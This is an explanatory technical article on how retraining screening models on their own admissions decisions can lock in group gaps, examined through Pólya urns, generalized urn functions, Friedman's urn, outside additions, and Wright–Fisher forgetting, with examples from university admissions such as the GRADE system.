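# Do Pólya urns and the Matthew effect predict permanent group gaps when a screening model is retrained on its own admissions?

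## Screening models, retraining and what counts as a permanent gap

A screening model is a statistical model that scores applicants to decide, or help decide, who gets a university place, a job or a loan. Retraining a model that is already in use means fitting it again on newer data. When those data come from the model's own decisions, earlier selections influence later ones, a loop called selection feedback. A group that did well early on by luck may then continue to do well.

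Two older ideas describe how luck can compound in this way. In a Pólya urn, someone draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour, which raises the chance of drawing that colour again. The Matthew effect is the tendency of earlier success to bring further success, beyond what merit explains. Whether a chance gap between two groups becomes permanent once a model trains on its own admissions depends on the details of the loop and on what "permanent" means, though both ideas make a permanent gap easy to believe in.

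### The retraining loop

As an example, a college admits students once a year from an applicant pool. A model scores each applicant's file, and a cutoff rule determines who gets an offer. The college either admits everyone above a fixed threshold or fills a fixed number of places from the highest score down. It then stores a label for each file, which is the fact it wants the model to predict. Before the next season, the staff refit the model on the files and labels from a set number of past years, called the training window, and use the new version to score the new pool.

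A fixed threshold suits decisions that can each be judged by their own profit or loss, such as loans. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, use the result that a lender minimises its loss by accepting everyone whose chance of repaying reaches a break-even point, which depends only on the costs. If a default costs nine times what a repaid loan earns, the break-even chance is 90%. The number of loans then rises and falls with the quality of the pool, and lending to one applicant doesn't prevent lending to another. When the number of places is fixed, the cutoff moves with the pool, and extra places for one group leave fewer for the others.

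The University of Texas at Austin used a system with most of these parts. Waters and Miikkulainen (2013), in *GRADE*, describe a model that estimated how likely the computer science department's committee was to admit each PhD applicant. They trained it on 1,467 applications from 2009 to 2012 and ran it on the 588 that arrived for 2013. It sorted these applications by score into 27 likely admits, 148 possible ones and 413 likely rejects, and only the middle group required a full review. People made every final decision and admitted 92 applicants.

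One of GRADE's most heavily weighted features gives past admissions a direct route into future scores. For each university, the model drew on the record of earlier applicants from there. If the committee had admitted *a* of them and rejected *r*, the estimated chance of admission was

(α + *a*) / (α + *a* + β + *r*),

where α and β are constants that keep the estimate sensible when cases are few. The model used the matching log odds. The chance of drawing a given colour from a Pólya urn has the same form, though in GRADE this was one of 58 features that carried any weight, and the committee did not draw lots. Gender, ethnicity and national origin got zero weight, which Waters and Miikkulainen took as a sign that the department admitted on academic merit. That inference is too quick. If two groups attend different universities, a gap between them can pass through the university feature.

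The training window determines how much one season can move the model. Waters and Miikkulainen expected the data to grow every year. If the department had kept every file, the 2013 season would have made up 29% of the data at the next refit. After ten seasons of that size, the newest would have made up 8%. If the department had kept only the last four seasons, each season would have made up about a quarter of the data for four years and then dropped out.

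The department had stopped using GRADE by December 2020, citing its potential to encode bias, in a statement that the AI Incident Database quotes. Admissions departments across the United States have since turned to AI for essays and transcripts, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colleges Are Letting AI Bots Help Make Decisions on Who to Admit* (2026). Fortune (2025) reported that Virginia Tech has replaced one of the two readers of each application essay with an AI model trained on past essays and the scoring rubric, and that a second person steps in when the model and the human reader differ by more than two points on a 12-point scale. The simplest mathematical models of the retraining loop omit the human judgment that came between the score and the decision at Austin and Virginia Tech.

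### Decision labels and outcome labels

GRADE's label was the committee's own decision. *Evaluating a Learned Admission-Prediction Model as a Replacement for Standardized Tests* (Lee, Kizilcec and Joachims, 2023) used the same kind of label to model 13,248 undergraduate applications to a selective American institution. Every applicant has a decision label as soon as decisions are sent, but it doesn't show how the applicant would have fared at the college.

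An outcome label records whether the student later graduated, the employee performed well or the borrower repaid. It is closer to what the college cares about, but it is missing for everyone the college turned away. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) coined the term "selective labels" in *The Selective Labels Problem* for outcomes that are observed only for the people selected. In their bail example, if the judge doesn't release a defendant, the court never learns whether the defendant would have returned for the hearing.

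Repayment outcomes are missing only for applicants who were refused loans, as D'Amour (2025) explains in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, drawing on his work with a small-loans company. When a model would have rejected someone the loan officers accepted, he could check the model against the repayment record, but when it would have accepted someone they refused, no such record existed. A model that wrongly rejects people therefore leaves much less evidence of its mistakes than one that wrongly accepts them.

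The analyst can also use a hybrid label, which keeps every applicant's file and counts an unseen outcome as a failure. Suppose 100 people from one group apply, the college admits 10, and 8 of those graduate. The group's success rate is 10% under the decision label, 80% under the outcome label, which covers only the ten people admitted, and 8% under the hybrid. In *Bias In, Bias Out?*, Rambachan and Roth (2019) model a biased decision-maker and show that the choice of label determines whether the algorithm inherits the bias or becomes biased in the opposite direction. Saying that a model trains on its own admissions is therefore incomplete without specifying the label.

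Data are also not the only route by which a decision comes back. Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, reviewed 27 papers and sorted the loops in them by the thing that the decision changes:

- In a sampling loop it changes who applies. A group with low admission rates may send fewer applicants the next year.
- In an individual loop it changes the people. Students who know the admission rule may study for it and end up better prepared.
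- In a feature loop it changes only what the college can observe, as when coaching lifts a test score and nothing else.
- In an ML model loop (ML stands for machine learning) it changes the training data, because a file and its outcome enter the data only if the college admitted the applicant.
- In an outcome loop it changes the outcome itself. A lender that charges a risky borrower more interest makes a default more likely.

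A college that retrains its model on the outcomes of the applicants it admitted creates an ML model loop. If it uses its admission decisions as labels instead, it can add every applicant's file to the training data, admitted or not, but its decisions still feed back into the model because they are the labels. Several loops can run at once, and one may widen or close a gap that another would leave unchanged.

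### Three gaps between groups

"Gap" can mean a difference in selection rate, which is the fraction of a group's applicants who get in. It can also mean the difference between a group's share of the places and its share of the applicants, or a difference in qualification, which is the fraction of a group who would succeed if admitted. The invented figures below are for two groups, A and B, competing for 100 places.

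| | Applicants (A, B) | Qualified (A, B) | Admitted (A, B) | Selection rates (A, B) | B's share of places and of applicants | Qualification gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| College 1 | 800, 200 | 400, 60 | 80, 20 | 10%, 10% | 20%, 20% | 20 points |
| College 2 | 800, 200 | 400, 100 | 92, 8 | 11.5%, 4% | 8%, 20% | none |
| College 3 | 760, 40 | 380, 20 | 95, 5 | 12.5%, 12.5% | 5%, 5% | none |

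College 1 selects the groups at equal rates although they differ in qualification, and College 2 does the reverse. With two groups and one pool, the selection-rate gap is zero exactly when the share gap is zero, but otherwise the two gaps can differ greatly in size. For example, a group that makes up 2% of applicants and wins no places has a share gap of only two percentage points.

Every gap is zero at College 3, but if it is College 1 some years later, most of group B has stopped applying and group B's share of the places has fallen from 20% to 5%. Gaps measured against current applicants don't show that loss, so any claim about shares needs a stated baseline.

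College 1 sees outcomes only for the applicants it admits, a problem known as selective labels. If everyone it admits is qualified, the qualification gap among its students is zero, and the college has no outcomes from which to learn of the 20-point gap among applicants. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove more generally in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* that a zero gap among accepted people does not imply a zero gap in the population.

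In the test data of Lee and colleagues, underrepresented minorities made up 14.6% of applicants and 26.9% of those the institution admitted. It admitted about 21% of minority applicants and 10% of everyone else. When the model had access to race, gender and similar attributes, minorities made up 22.9% of the applicants it ranked in the top pool. Without those attributes, they made up 14.6%, the same as their share of applicants. Refitting a model can therefore change a group gap through the choice of inputs alone, without any feedback.

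Even for selection rates, a difference and a ratio can move in opposite directions. *The Accuracy Trap* (2026) shows that when scores follow a bell curve and one group has a higher mean, the ratio of its selection rate to the other group's grows as places become scarcer. Suppose two groups of equal size have means half a standard deviation apart. If the cutoff admits about 60% of all applicants, the higher group's selection rate is 1.4 times the lower group's, and the rates differ by 19 percentage points. If the cutoff admits 4.5%, the ratio rises to 2.9 while the difference falls to about 4 points. A college that cuts its intake can therefore report a growing or shrinking gap from the same applicants, depending on which measure it uses.

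### Drift, fixed points and four kinds of permanence

Let *x* be a group's share of the places. The drift at *x* is the change to expect in the next round, given that the share now stands at *x*:

drift(*x*) = E[*x*<sub>next</sub> − *x* | *x*].

A fixed point is a value at which the drift is zero. If a group's share closes a tenth of its distance to 50% each year, the drift is minus one percentage point at 60% and plus one at 40%. Small departures from 50% shrink, so 50% is a stable fixed point. With the signs reversed, the drift at 50% is still zero, but a share of 60% tends to rise to 61% and then further, so 50% is an unstable fixed point. If the drift is zero everywhere, every share is a fixed point and only chance changes the group's share.

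The rest of each year's change is due to chance, which has a larger effect in small pools. The long-run outcome depends on whether these random shocks die out. They shrink if the training archive keeps growing, because each new season shifts the group's overall share by less than the last, but they don't shrink if the model is trained on a four-year window.

Self-reinforcement alone does not determine where a system ends up. Pagan and colleagues point out that positive feedback guarantees instability only in linear systems, and that effects such as saturation can stabilise a nonlinear one. Strictly, a permanent gap is one that does not close under the system's own dynamics, but people use "permanent" for four different behaviours.

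A group's share may settle at a random value and stay there when the drift is zero across a whole range of shares and the shocks die out. If the same college were run again from the same start, its share would settle at a different value. If an outside intervention moves the settled share by a few points, the share does not drift back.

Exclusion is a harsher outcome, in which the group's selection rate goes to zero. If the model is trained on outcome labels, the college then gets no new data about the group that could correct a mistake when the model is refit. A sampling loop can even remove the group from the applicant pool, a possibility that Pagan and colleagues raise for college admissions.

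A system may instead have a stable fixed point at an unequal level and return to it after a shock. In *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies*, Pokharel, Sen and colleagues (2025) model two identical groups that compete for a fixed number of college places over many generations. Attending college raises the chance of being well qualified in the next round. They then add a slight extra boost for whichever group is ahead, so that one group gains a lead by chance and the boost maintains it. The size of the lasting lead depends on the rules of the model.

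A steady share is not enough to show that a system has a stable equilibrium. In one simulation by Pagan and colleagues, a platform with 1,000 users recommended an item to those predicted to like it, and the other users left. Each newcomer's probability of belonging to a group equaled that group's current share. The less interested group fell from 504 users to 89 over 10,000 steps and stayed there, which Pagan and colleagues read as a sign of a locally stable equilibrium. But users who get the recommendation never leave, so turnover stops once everyone gets it, and the share may have frozen wherever it was at that point. Testing for an equilibrium would require changing the share and seeing whether it returns. The gap also did not come from chance, since the groups differed in interest from the start.

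Gaps can also fade and recur. Without the extra boost, the two groups in the model of Pokharel and colleagues are equal on average in the long run, but chance keeps creating gaps between them, especially when populations are small. The more students benefit from attending the college, the longer each gap takes to close. No single gap here is permanent in the strict sense, but someone who looks in an arbitrary year may well find one and could easily think it is permanent.

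These four behaviours call for different remedies. A single correction would last in a system that settles at a random level, but would wear off in one that returns to an unequal level. So we need to know which of the four the Pólya urn predicts, and which a screening model shows when a college retrains it on its own admissions.

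## The Pólya urn and how early chance becomes a lasting share

A standard Pólya urn starts with *a* balls of one colour and *b* of another, and every ball drawn goes back with one new ball of the same colour. Eggenberger and Pólya published the scheme in 1923 as a model of contagion. Statisticians of the time described rare events with the Poisson law, which assumes independent events. Vacek (1932) recounts in *Sur la loi de Polya régissant les faits corrélatifs. I* that this law failed for contagious diseases because one case affects the next. In *Generalized Pólya urns via stochastic approximation*, Renlund (2010) gives the example of a doctor whose first patient of the day has an even chance of having a disease. If that patient has it, the next patient's chance rises to two-thirds. Andrey Markov had studied the same urn by 1907. The law of large numbers says that the average of many independent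 draws settles at a predictable value, and according to *Re-inventing Willis*, Markov wanted to know what happens to this law when the draws are dependent.

### Six draws by hand

To apply the urn to admissions, read the colours as groups A and B and the balls as past admissions. Each draw admits one person, and the chance that this person belongs to group A equals A's share of everyone admitted so far. The starting balls are the admissions already on file. Here is one possible run from a start of one ball each:

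| Draw | Chance of A | Group drawn | Balls afterwards (A, B) | A's share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | A | 2, 1 | 67% |
| 2 | 2/3 | A | 3, 1 | 75% |
| 3 | 3/4 | B | 3, 2 | 60% |
| 4 | 3/5 | A | 4, 2 | 67% |
| 5 | 4/6 | A | 5, 2 | 71% |
| 6 | 5/7 | B | 5, 3 | 62.5% |

The two groups differ only in the luck of the draws, yet A now has a 62.5% chance of getting the seventh place. A's share also moves less as the urn fills. The first draw changed it by 17 percentage points and the sixth by 9. With 500 A balls and 300 B balls in the urn, one more draw would change it by less than a tenth of a point.

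### Why a lead in share is not expected to grow

In *The Enduring Appeal of the Probabilist's Urn*, Mailler (2023) calls Pólya urns the simplest model of the rich-get-richer phenomenon. The leading group's expected lead does grow in number of balls, but its expected share stays constant. After the six draws above, A has 5 of the 8 balls, a lead of two. If the urn grows to 800 balls, A's expected lead grows to 200, but its expected share is still 62.5%.

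The seventh draw shows why. With probability 5/8, A wins the place and its share rises to 6/9. With probability 3/8, B wins it and A's share falls to 5/9. The average of the two results is

(5/8)(6/9) + (3/8)(5/9) = 45/72 = 5/8.

A is more likely to gain than to lose, but it gains only 4 points when it wins and loses 7 when it doesn't. The same balance holds for any share *x* in an urn of *N* balls:

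E[*x*<sub>next</sub> | *x*] = *x* · (*xN* + 1)/(*N* + 1) + (1 − *x*) · *xN*/(*N* + 1) = *x*.

Probabilists call a process with this property a martingale. The urn has no drift toward inequality or back toward equality, whatever the present share. Franchini (2025) expresses this in *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth* with the urn function, which gives the probability that the next ball is of a given colour for each present share of that colour. In the standard urn, this probability equals the share itself, so every share is a fixed point.

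Individual runs can end with larger gaps even though the drift is zero. If the urn starts with 5 balls for A and 3 for B, A's expected lead stays at 25 percentage points (62.5% against 37.5%) however long the process runs, but B ends up ahead in about 23% of runs. The average size of the final gap, regardless of which group leads, is about 34 points. Chance spreads the runs out in both directions, so an urn that starts with no gap can end with a large one.

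### Where the share settles

The share converges to a limit in each run, but the limit varies from run to run. Pemantle (2007) remarks in *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* that people outside probability theory often need a long explanation of this random limit, and that researchers in other fields have rediscovered it under names such as "lock-in".

The share settles because the random changes to it shrink quickly enough. *A martingale approach for Pólya urn processes* (2020) gives the variance of the next change as *x*(1 − *x*)/(*N* + 1)² when each draw adds one ball, where *x* is the current share and *N* is the number of balls in the urn. A sum of terms like 1/*N*² stays finite even over infinitely many draws, so the total variance of the remaining changes is limited and shrinks as the urn grows.

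From a start of one ball each, we can work out the distribution of the final share by counting. The run in the table had probability

(1/2)(2/3)(1/4)(3/5)(4/6)(2/7) = 48/5,040 = 1/105.

Any other order of four A's and two B's has the same probability, and there are 15 such orders, so the chance of four A's in six draws is 15/105, or 1/7. Every other count of A's from zero to six also has a 1/7 chance. Mailler shows that after *n* draws, every possible count of A's has probability 1/(*n* + 1). A college that admitted 1,000 people in this way would be as likely to take 900 from group A as 500. In the limit, A's share is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1.

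For other starts, the final share is a random draw from the distribution Beta(*a*, *b*), a family of curves on the interval from 0 to 1. Its density at *x* is proportional to

*x*<sup>*a*−1</sup>(1 − *x*)<sup>*b*−1</sup>.

The mean is *a*/(*a* + *b*), the starting share, as the martingale property requires. The variance is

*ab* / ((*a* + *b*)²(*a* + *b* + 1)).

The final factor, *a* + *b* + 1, makes the variance fall as the starting number of balls grows. Two urns that start at 50% have the same expected final share, but if one starts with far more balls, its final share varies much less from run to run.

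### Exchangeability and the weight of early draws

The 15 orders had equal probabilities because the draws are exchangeable, meaning that the probability of a sequence depends on how many balls of each colour it contains and not on their order. Reordering the draws rearranges the numerators and leaves the denominators unchanged. Vacek pointed out in 1932 that more complicated rules for returning balls lose this property, and Pemantle calls exchangeability a stroke of luck.

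Exchangeability makes the urn equivalent to a coin with a randomly chosen bias. Suppose we pick a number between 0 and 1 at random, make a coin that lands on A with that probability, and flip it for every admission. According to Mailler, the record of flips then has the same distribution as the record of an urn that starts with one ball for each group. For other starting counts, we pick the coin's bias from Beta(*a*, *b*), as *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics* (2024) sets out.

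Past admissions affect later ones in the urn but not with the coin, which favors one group from the start. Someone who has only the sequence of admissions can't tell which process produced it, so a stable gap in admissions data is not by itself evidence of feedback. An intervention would distinguish the two, because adding ten B balls to the urn raises B's chance in every later draw, while adding ten B's to the record of coin flips doesn't change the coin.

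Early draws matter most because each one makes up a larger part of the urn and influences more of the later draws. The variance formulas show that the first *n* draws account for a fraction *n*/(*n* + *a* + *b*) of the variance of the final share, so half the variance comes from the draws that first double the size of the urn. If the urn starts with one ball of each color, the first two draws account for half the variance and the first 18 for 90%. If it starts with 50 of each, it takes 100 draws to account for half and 900 to account for 90%.

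This does not conflict with exchangeability, which means that in a complete record, the first draw and the hundredth are equally informative about the final share. But a change to the urn has a larger effect the earlier it comes. Adding one B ball to an urn with one of each raises B's expected final share from 50% to 67%. Adding it to an urn with 50 of each raises the share to only 50.5%. Similarly, a college could cancel a lead of 5 to 3 with two extra admissions from group B, but would need 200 to cancel a lead of 500 to 300.

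### How the size of the start changes the result

The figures below are calculations from the Beta distribution for urns that start with equal numbers and add one ball per draw.

| Starting balls (A, B) | Standard deviation of A's final share | Chance of ending outside 40–60% | Chance of ending outside 30–70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 0.29 | 80% | 60% |
| 5, 5 | 0.15 | 53% | 20% |
| 50, 50 | 0.05 | 4% | under 0.01% |

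For the second row, the variance is 25/(100 × 11), or 0.0227, so the standard deviation is 0.15. The chance of ending outside 40–60% comes from an identity in *The equalization probability of the Pólya urn* (Wallstrom, 2011) that links the Beta distribution to repeated independent trials. The probability that a Beta(5, 5) draw falls below 0.4 equals the probability of at least five successes in nine independent trials, each with a 40% chance of success. This probability is 26.7%, and by symmetry the chance of ending above 60% is the same.

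So the urn makes a large gap between identical groups likely only when the starting stock is small. With 50 past admissions from each group, a final split more lopsided than 60 to 40 is already unusual. Franchini distinguishes urns that start with a few balls from urns whose starting balls make up a fixed fraction of the final total. In the second case, the share stays at its starting value as the urn becomes very large, because the remaining draws can no longer move it noticeably. A college with a long archive of past admissions is closer to the second case.

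Starting with many balls preserves an initial gap just as well as it preserves equality. Wallstrom calculated the chance that the trailing group ever draws level. This is twice its chance of finishing ahead, because it must draw level first, and each group is then equally likely to finish ahead. The chance is 51% from a start of 6 and 4, but about 4% from 60 and 40, which is the same share. Antal, Ben-Naim and Krapivsky (2010) give the general rule in *First Passage Properties of the Pólya Urn Process* that a tie has an appreciable chance only if the initial difference is of the order of the square root of the total. A lead of 2 in 10 is within that range, while a lead of 20 in 100 is twice the square root. Janson (2025) proves in *A note on Pólya urns* that any initial majority, however small, has a positive probability of lasting through every draw.

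The spread of final shares depends on the size of the starting stock relative to the number of balls each draw adds. *Variations on Reinforced Random Walks* (2023) states that if every draw adds Δ balls of the drawn colour, the limit becomes Beta(*a*/Δ, *b*/Δ). An urn that starts with 50 balls of each colour and adds ten per draw therefore has the same spread of final shares as one that starts with 5 of each and adds one. In admissions, 100 old files do little to limit the effect of early chance if each new decision counts ten times as much as an old one.

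The final share varies less when the model is refit after every ten separately drawn admissions than when it is refit after each one. If a college starts with five past admissions from each group and then admits ten people a year, drawing each person's group separately with the shares from the start of the year, the standard deviation of the final share is about 0.125. It is 0.15 when the share changes after every admission. Luck early in a year can't affect the rest of that year's admissions, so less of it compounds.

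In GRADE, the PhD admissions model at Austin, the constants α and β in the university formula likewise act as the balls an urn starts with, with admission and rejection as the two colours.

### What the urn assumes and what kind of gap it produces

The two groups in the standard urn differ only in their past numbers. The urn also has no applicant pool, so the starting balls determine which share counts as neutral. If the groups apply in equal numbers, a 60% share for A means that A's selection rate is 1.5 times B's, and an 80% share means it is four times B's. If B makes up only 20% of applicants, a 50–50 split of the places is a large share gap in B's favour.

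The urn selects at random, in proportion to past selections. A group with 60% of past admissions has exactly a 60% chance of getting each new place, so its expected share stays at 60%. This zero drift depends on exact proportionality. Urns behave differently if they add more balls for one group than another, receive balls from outside, or give less weight to old draws. A model that admits the highest-scoring applicants also behaves differently, because a small difference in scores can decide every place near the cutoff.

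The urn keeps every ball, so an admission from the first year counts as much as one from last week. It therefore resembles a college that retrains its model on all past admissions rather than only those from the last four years.

The draws also carry no information about quality, because a new ball records only that someone from group A got a place, not how that person did afterwards. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) apply the urn to two areas with the same crime rate. They show that the long-run estimate is a random draw that depends only on the starting balls, so collecting more data never shows that the areas are equal. They name hiring and college admissions among the settings with similar feedback. But if a college also records graduation, its model could in principle use that information to correct a gap that arose by chance.

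Under these assumptions, the urn produces a frozen random share, the first of the four kinds of permanence described earlier. A gap that returns after it is corrected, or one that repeatedly opens and closes, must come from a different mechanism.

The standard urn does not exclude either group. As long as both start with at least one ball, both keep winning places indefinitely, and the probability that either group's share shrinks to zero is zero. A group can still end up with very little. If each group starts with one ball, B has about a 1% chance of winning none of the first 100 places and a 5% chance of ending with less than 5% of the total. If each starts with five, the chance of B ending below 5% falls to about 1 in 30,000. Such lopsided outcomes are most likely when each draw adds far more balls than the urn started with. If an urn starts with one ball of each kind and adds ten per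 draw, one group ends with more than 95% of the balls in about three-quarters of runs, although the other group always has some chance of winning the next place.

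## Urns with unequal rewards, outside additions or forgetting

In the standard urn, a group's chance of the next place equals its share of past admissions. Hill, Lane and Sudderth (1980), in *A Strong Law for Some Generalized Urn Processes*, worked out where the share settles under other rules. Their urn still gains one ball per draw, but group A's chance of that ball when its share is *x* can be any continuous function *f*(*x*), called the urn function.

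### Reading the urn function

We can read the long-run behaviour from a graph of *f*(*x*) and the diagonal line *f*(*x*) = *x*. Where the curve lies above the diagonal, A wins more of the new places than its present share, so its share tends to rise. Where the curve lies below, A's share tends to fall. In an urn of *N* balls,

drift(*x*) = (*f*(*x*) − *x*)/(*N* + 1).

The fixed points are the shares at which the curve meets the diagonal. At a stable fixed point, the curve crosses from above the diagonal to below it as *x* increases, normally with a slope below 1. At an unstable one, it crosses from below to above.

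Hill and colleagues proved that the share always converges to a fixed point of *f*. If *f* stays strictly between 0 and 1, the share has a positive probability of converging to any fixed point where the slope of *f* is below 1, and zero probability of converging to one where the slope is above 1. An urn function with two stable fixed points therefore has two possible long-run shares, and chance determines which one each run reaches.

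The standard urn's function is the diagonal, which has a slope of 1. If the curve bends slightly, the only fixed points left are the few where it still meets the diagonal, and the urn is no longer equivalent to a coin of unknown bias. *Exchangeable Urn Processes* (Hill, Lane and Sudderth, 1985) showed that no other urn in this class has exchangeable draws, unless the draws are independent or all have the same colour.

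The curve can also touch the diagonal without crossing it. According to *When are touchpoints limits for generalized Pólya urns?*, whether the share can settle at such a point depends on how steeply the gap between curve and diagonal closes on the side from which the share approaches. The share can settle there if the curve is smooth.

The slope also determines how long the share takes to settle. Near a fixed point where the slope is *s*, the expected distance from it changes in proportion to *N*<sup>*s*−1</sup>, a rule that Franchini derives for large urns. At a slope of 0.5, the distance halves when the urn grows fourfold. At a slope of 0.9, halving it takes about a thousandfold growth, or about a thousand years for a college that starts with one year of admissions on file and admits the same number every year. At a slope of 1.1, the distance takes equally long to double. The share in an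 urn close to the standard one may therefore hardly change over any realistic period, even though its eventual limit is quite different.

Recent work extends this theory without changing the convergence result. *Large deviations for Generalized Polya Urns with non-binary increments* (2025) covers urns whose count can rise by more than one at each step. Franchini (2026), in *Cumulant Generating Function of the Hill-Lane-Sudderth urn model*, points out that the fixed points alone don't show how improbable other final shares are, and derives a formula for studying these probabilities for a wide class of urn functions.

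### Power reinforcement and majority votes

A power urn raises each group's share to a power γ before comparing them:

*f*(*x*) = *x*<sup>γ</sup> / (*x*<sup>γ</sup> + (1 − *x*)<sup>γ</sup>).

With γ = 1, this is the standard urn. With γ = 2, a group that holds 60% of past admissions has a 69% chance of the next place, and with γ = ½ it has a 55% chance. At an equal split, the slope of this chance against the group's share is γ, so a 50% share is unstable when γ is above 1 and stable when γ is below 1.

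When γ is above 1, one group's share goes to 100%, and after some point that group wins every remaining place. Franchini takes this result from Khanin and Khanin's model of a growing neuron, in which several branches compete and only one continues to grow. It can happen at once. If γ = 2 and each group starts with one ball, the chance that A wins every place from the first draw onward is

(1/2)(4/5)(9/10)(16/17)… = π/sinh π ≈ 27%.

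The chance is the same for B, so in 54% of runs the losing group never wins a place. In the standard urn the corresponding product is (1/2)(2/3)(3/4)…, which tends to zero.

When γ is below 1, the share returns to 50%. For example, a group with 60% of past admissions receives only 55% of new ones, so its lead shrinks. Past success still raises the chance of further success, because 55% is more than half, so the Matthew effect is compatible with a gap that closes. A group's lead grows only if its share of new admissions is higher than its share of past ones.

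Majority voting also produces this kind of growth. Suppose each new place goes to whichever group has the majority among three past admissions, picked at random with replacement. All three belong to A with probability *x*³ and exactly two do with probability 3*x*²(1 − *x*), so

*f*(*x*) = 3*x*² − 2*x*³.

A group with 60% of the places has a 65% chance of getting the next one. At an equal split, the slope of that chance against the group's share is 1.5, and the share ends at 0 or 100%. Economists have used this urn to explain how one of two competing technologies can capture a market after a few early sales, an outcome they call lock-in.

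A little disagreement with the majority changes the limit. In a version that Franchini analyses, each newcomer follows the majority of three with probability *p* and otherwise does the opposite. If *p* is at most 5/6, the share returns to 50%. Above 5/6, it settles at one of two levels,

½ ± ½√((6*p* − 5)/(2*p* − 1)).

With *p* = 0.8 the groups end up equal, while with *p* = 0.9 one group ends with 85%, and chance determines only which one. If an intervention reduces the leader's share to 60%, the share tends to return to 85%. If it reduces the share below 50%, the share tends to fall to 15%, leaving the other group with 85%.

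*Exact log-odds representation and mean-field criticality of a growing social group model* (2026) finds a similar threshold in a model of a social group that admits new members. When each decision depends on several existing members, the share returns to one half unless one parameter exceeds a critical value, in which case it settles at one of two unequal levels.

As in the standard urn, starting with many balls helps a group that is clearly ahead keep its lead, but with only a few balls at the start, the early draws can move the share to either level.

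### Friedman's urn and places filled from outside

Friedman's urn adds balls of both colours at each draw: *a* of the colour drawn and *b* of the other. The expected fraction of new balls that belong to A is

(*ax* + *b*(1 − *x*))/(*a* + *b*).

With *a* = 2 and *b* = 1, a colour that makes up 60% of the urn gets 53% of the new balls on average. Renlund gives the drift as proportional to *b*(1 − 2*x*), which always points toward 50%. The share therefore returns to 50% for any positive *b*, whatever balls the urn starts with.

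The size of *b* still determines whether anyone would see the return. The slope is (*a* − *b*)/(*a* + *b*), which gives these times for a gap to halve:

| Balls added (same colour, other colour) | Growth of the urn needed to halve a gap |
|---|---|
| 2, 1 | 2.8-fold |
| 9, 1 | 32-fold |
| 99, 1 | about 10<sup>15</sup>-fold |

In the last case, a college would in practice see the frozen share of a standard urn.

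Friedman's extra balls always favour the group that the draw did not pick. Balls can also come from a source that ignores the draws. Franchini models wealth this way, with each new unit of money partly a fixed salary and partly a return on what people already own. In admissions, suppose a fraction *r* of the places is split between the two groups in a fixed mix, with a proportion *g* for A, and the standard urn fills the rest. A's expected fraction of the new places is then *rg* + (1 − *r*)*x*, where *x* is its current share, and that share converges to *g*.

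Whether a gap is permanent depends on the mix of outside additions. If the mix is even, every gap eventually fades. If it is 60 to 40, the urn has a permanent 60 to 40 gap and returns to it after a correction. The return is slow when few places are filled from outside, because the slope, 1 − *r*, is then close to 1. With a tenth of places filled from outside, the urn must grow about a thousandfold to halve a gap.

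Under power reinforcement, more outside places are needed to keep an equal split stable. When the outside mix is even, the slope at an equal split is γ(1 − *r*), so equality is stable only if this product is below 1. With γ = 2, more than half of all places must come from outside the loop. If fewer do, a small lead grows, although the trailing group keeps its share of the outside places.

### Unequal rewards

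The groups may also differ in how much each admission adds to the record. Suppose a college stores a file only when the student completes a follow-up survey, and students from group A complete it more often. Then, on average, an admission from A adds more to the urn than one from B.

Renlund covers this case, Friedman's urn and many others with a single result. The rule takes the form of a 2×2 replacement matrix. Its entries are numbers of balls added, unlike the *a* and *b* that earlier stood for starting balls:

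| | A balls added | B balls added |
|---|---|---|
| Draw from A | *a* | *b* |
| Draw from B | *c* | *d* |

A draw from A has probability *x*. It changes A's share by *a* − (*a* + *b*)*x*, divided by the new number of balls. A draw from B has probability 1 − *x* and changes the share by *c* − (*c* + *d*)*x*, divided in the same way. Weighting the two by their probabilities gives a quadratic that has the same sign as the drift in a large urn:

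*x*(*a* − (*a* + *b*)*x*) + (1 − *x*)(*c* − (*c* + *d*)*x*) = (*c* + *d* − *a* − *b*)*x*² + (*a* − 2*c* − *d*)*x* + *c*.

Renlund proved that A's share converges to a root of this quadratic between 0 and 1. If there are two such roots, the limit is the stable one, where the quadratic slopes downward. The starting balls don't affect the limit as long as the urn starts with at least one of each colour. The only exception is *a* = *d* with *b* = *c* = 0, when all three coefficients are zero and the share has the random Beta limit of the standard urn.

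With unequal rewards and no other additions (*b* = *c* = 0), the quadratic reduces to (*a* − *d*)*x*(1 − *x*). If *a* is larger than *d*, this is positive for every share between 0 and 1, so A's share goes to 100% regardless of luck, even if A starts far behind. Group B's share shrinks to zero, but B still wins an occasional place. Franchini calls this dominance, as distinct from fixation.

The time this takes depends heavily on the difference in rewards. Ignoring chance, the ratio of A's balls to B's grows as A's number of balls raised to the power (*a* − *d*)/*a*. If A earns two balls for each of B's, a large urn that starts even must grow 45-fold before B's share falls to 10%. If A earns six balls for every five of B's, the urn must grow about 300,000-fold. So even a small difference in rewards determines the limit, but it barely affects the share for a long time.

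Outside additions prevent this takeover. Suppose a draw from A earns two balls and a draw from B earns one, and every draw also adds one ball of each colour from outside. Then *a* = 3, *b* = 1, *c* = 1 and *d* = 2, and the quadratic is

−*x*² − *x* + 1,

whose root between 0 and 1 is 0.618. A's share settles at 62% instead of 100%. With five outside balls of each colour per draw, it settles at 52.5%. The unequal reward still causes a permanent gap, but the outside balls determine its size. Ensign and colleagues apply the same lemma to police patrols, where the rewards are discovered crimes and the outside additions are residents' reports.

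### Forgetting old admissions

If a college retrains on recent admissions only, old balls leave the urn and chance keeps moving the share.

In the simplest case, a college admits *n* people each round, and each of them belongs to group A with a probability equal to A's share of the previous round's *n* admissions. This is the Wright–Fisher model, which geneticists use for a gene that comes in two versions with no effect on survival. *An introduction to the mathematical structure of the Wright–Fisher model* describes it as random sampling with replacement from one generation to form the next. As in the standard urn, the expected change in A's share is zero each round. But once the college admits nobody from B in a round, it can never admit anyone from B again. With probability 1, one of the groups eventually disappears.

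*Structural Drift* applies the same mathematics to a chain of learners, each trained on the previous one's output. This setup is close to a model retrained on its own selections. The expected share doesn't change from one learner to the next, but sampling error still moves the chain toward a share of 0% or 100%.

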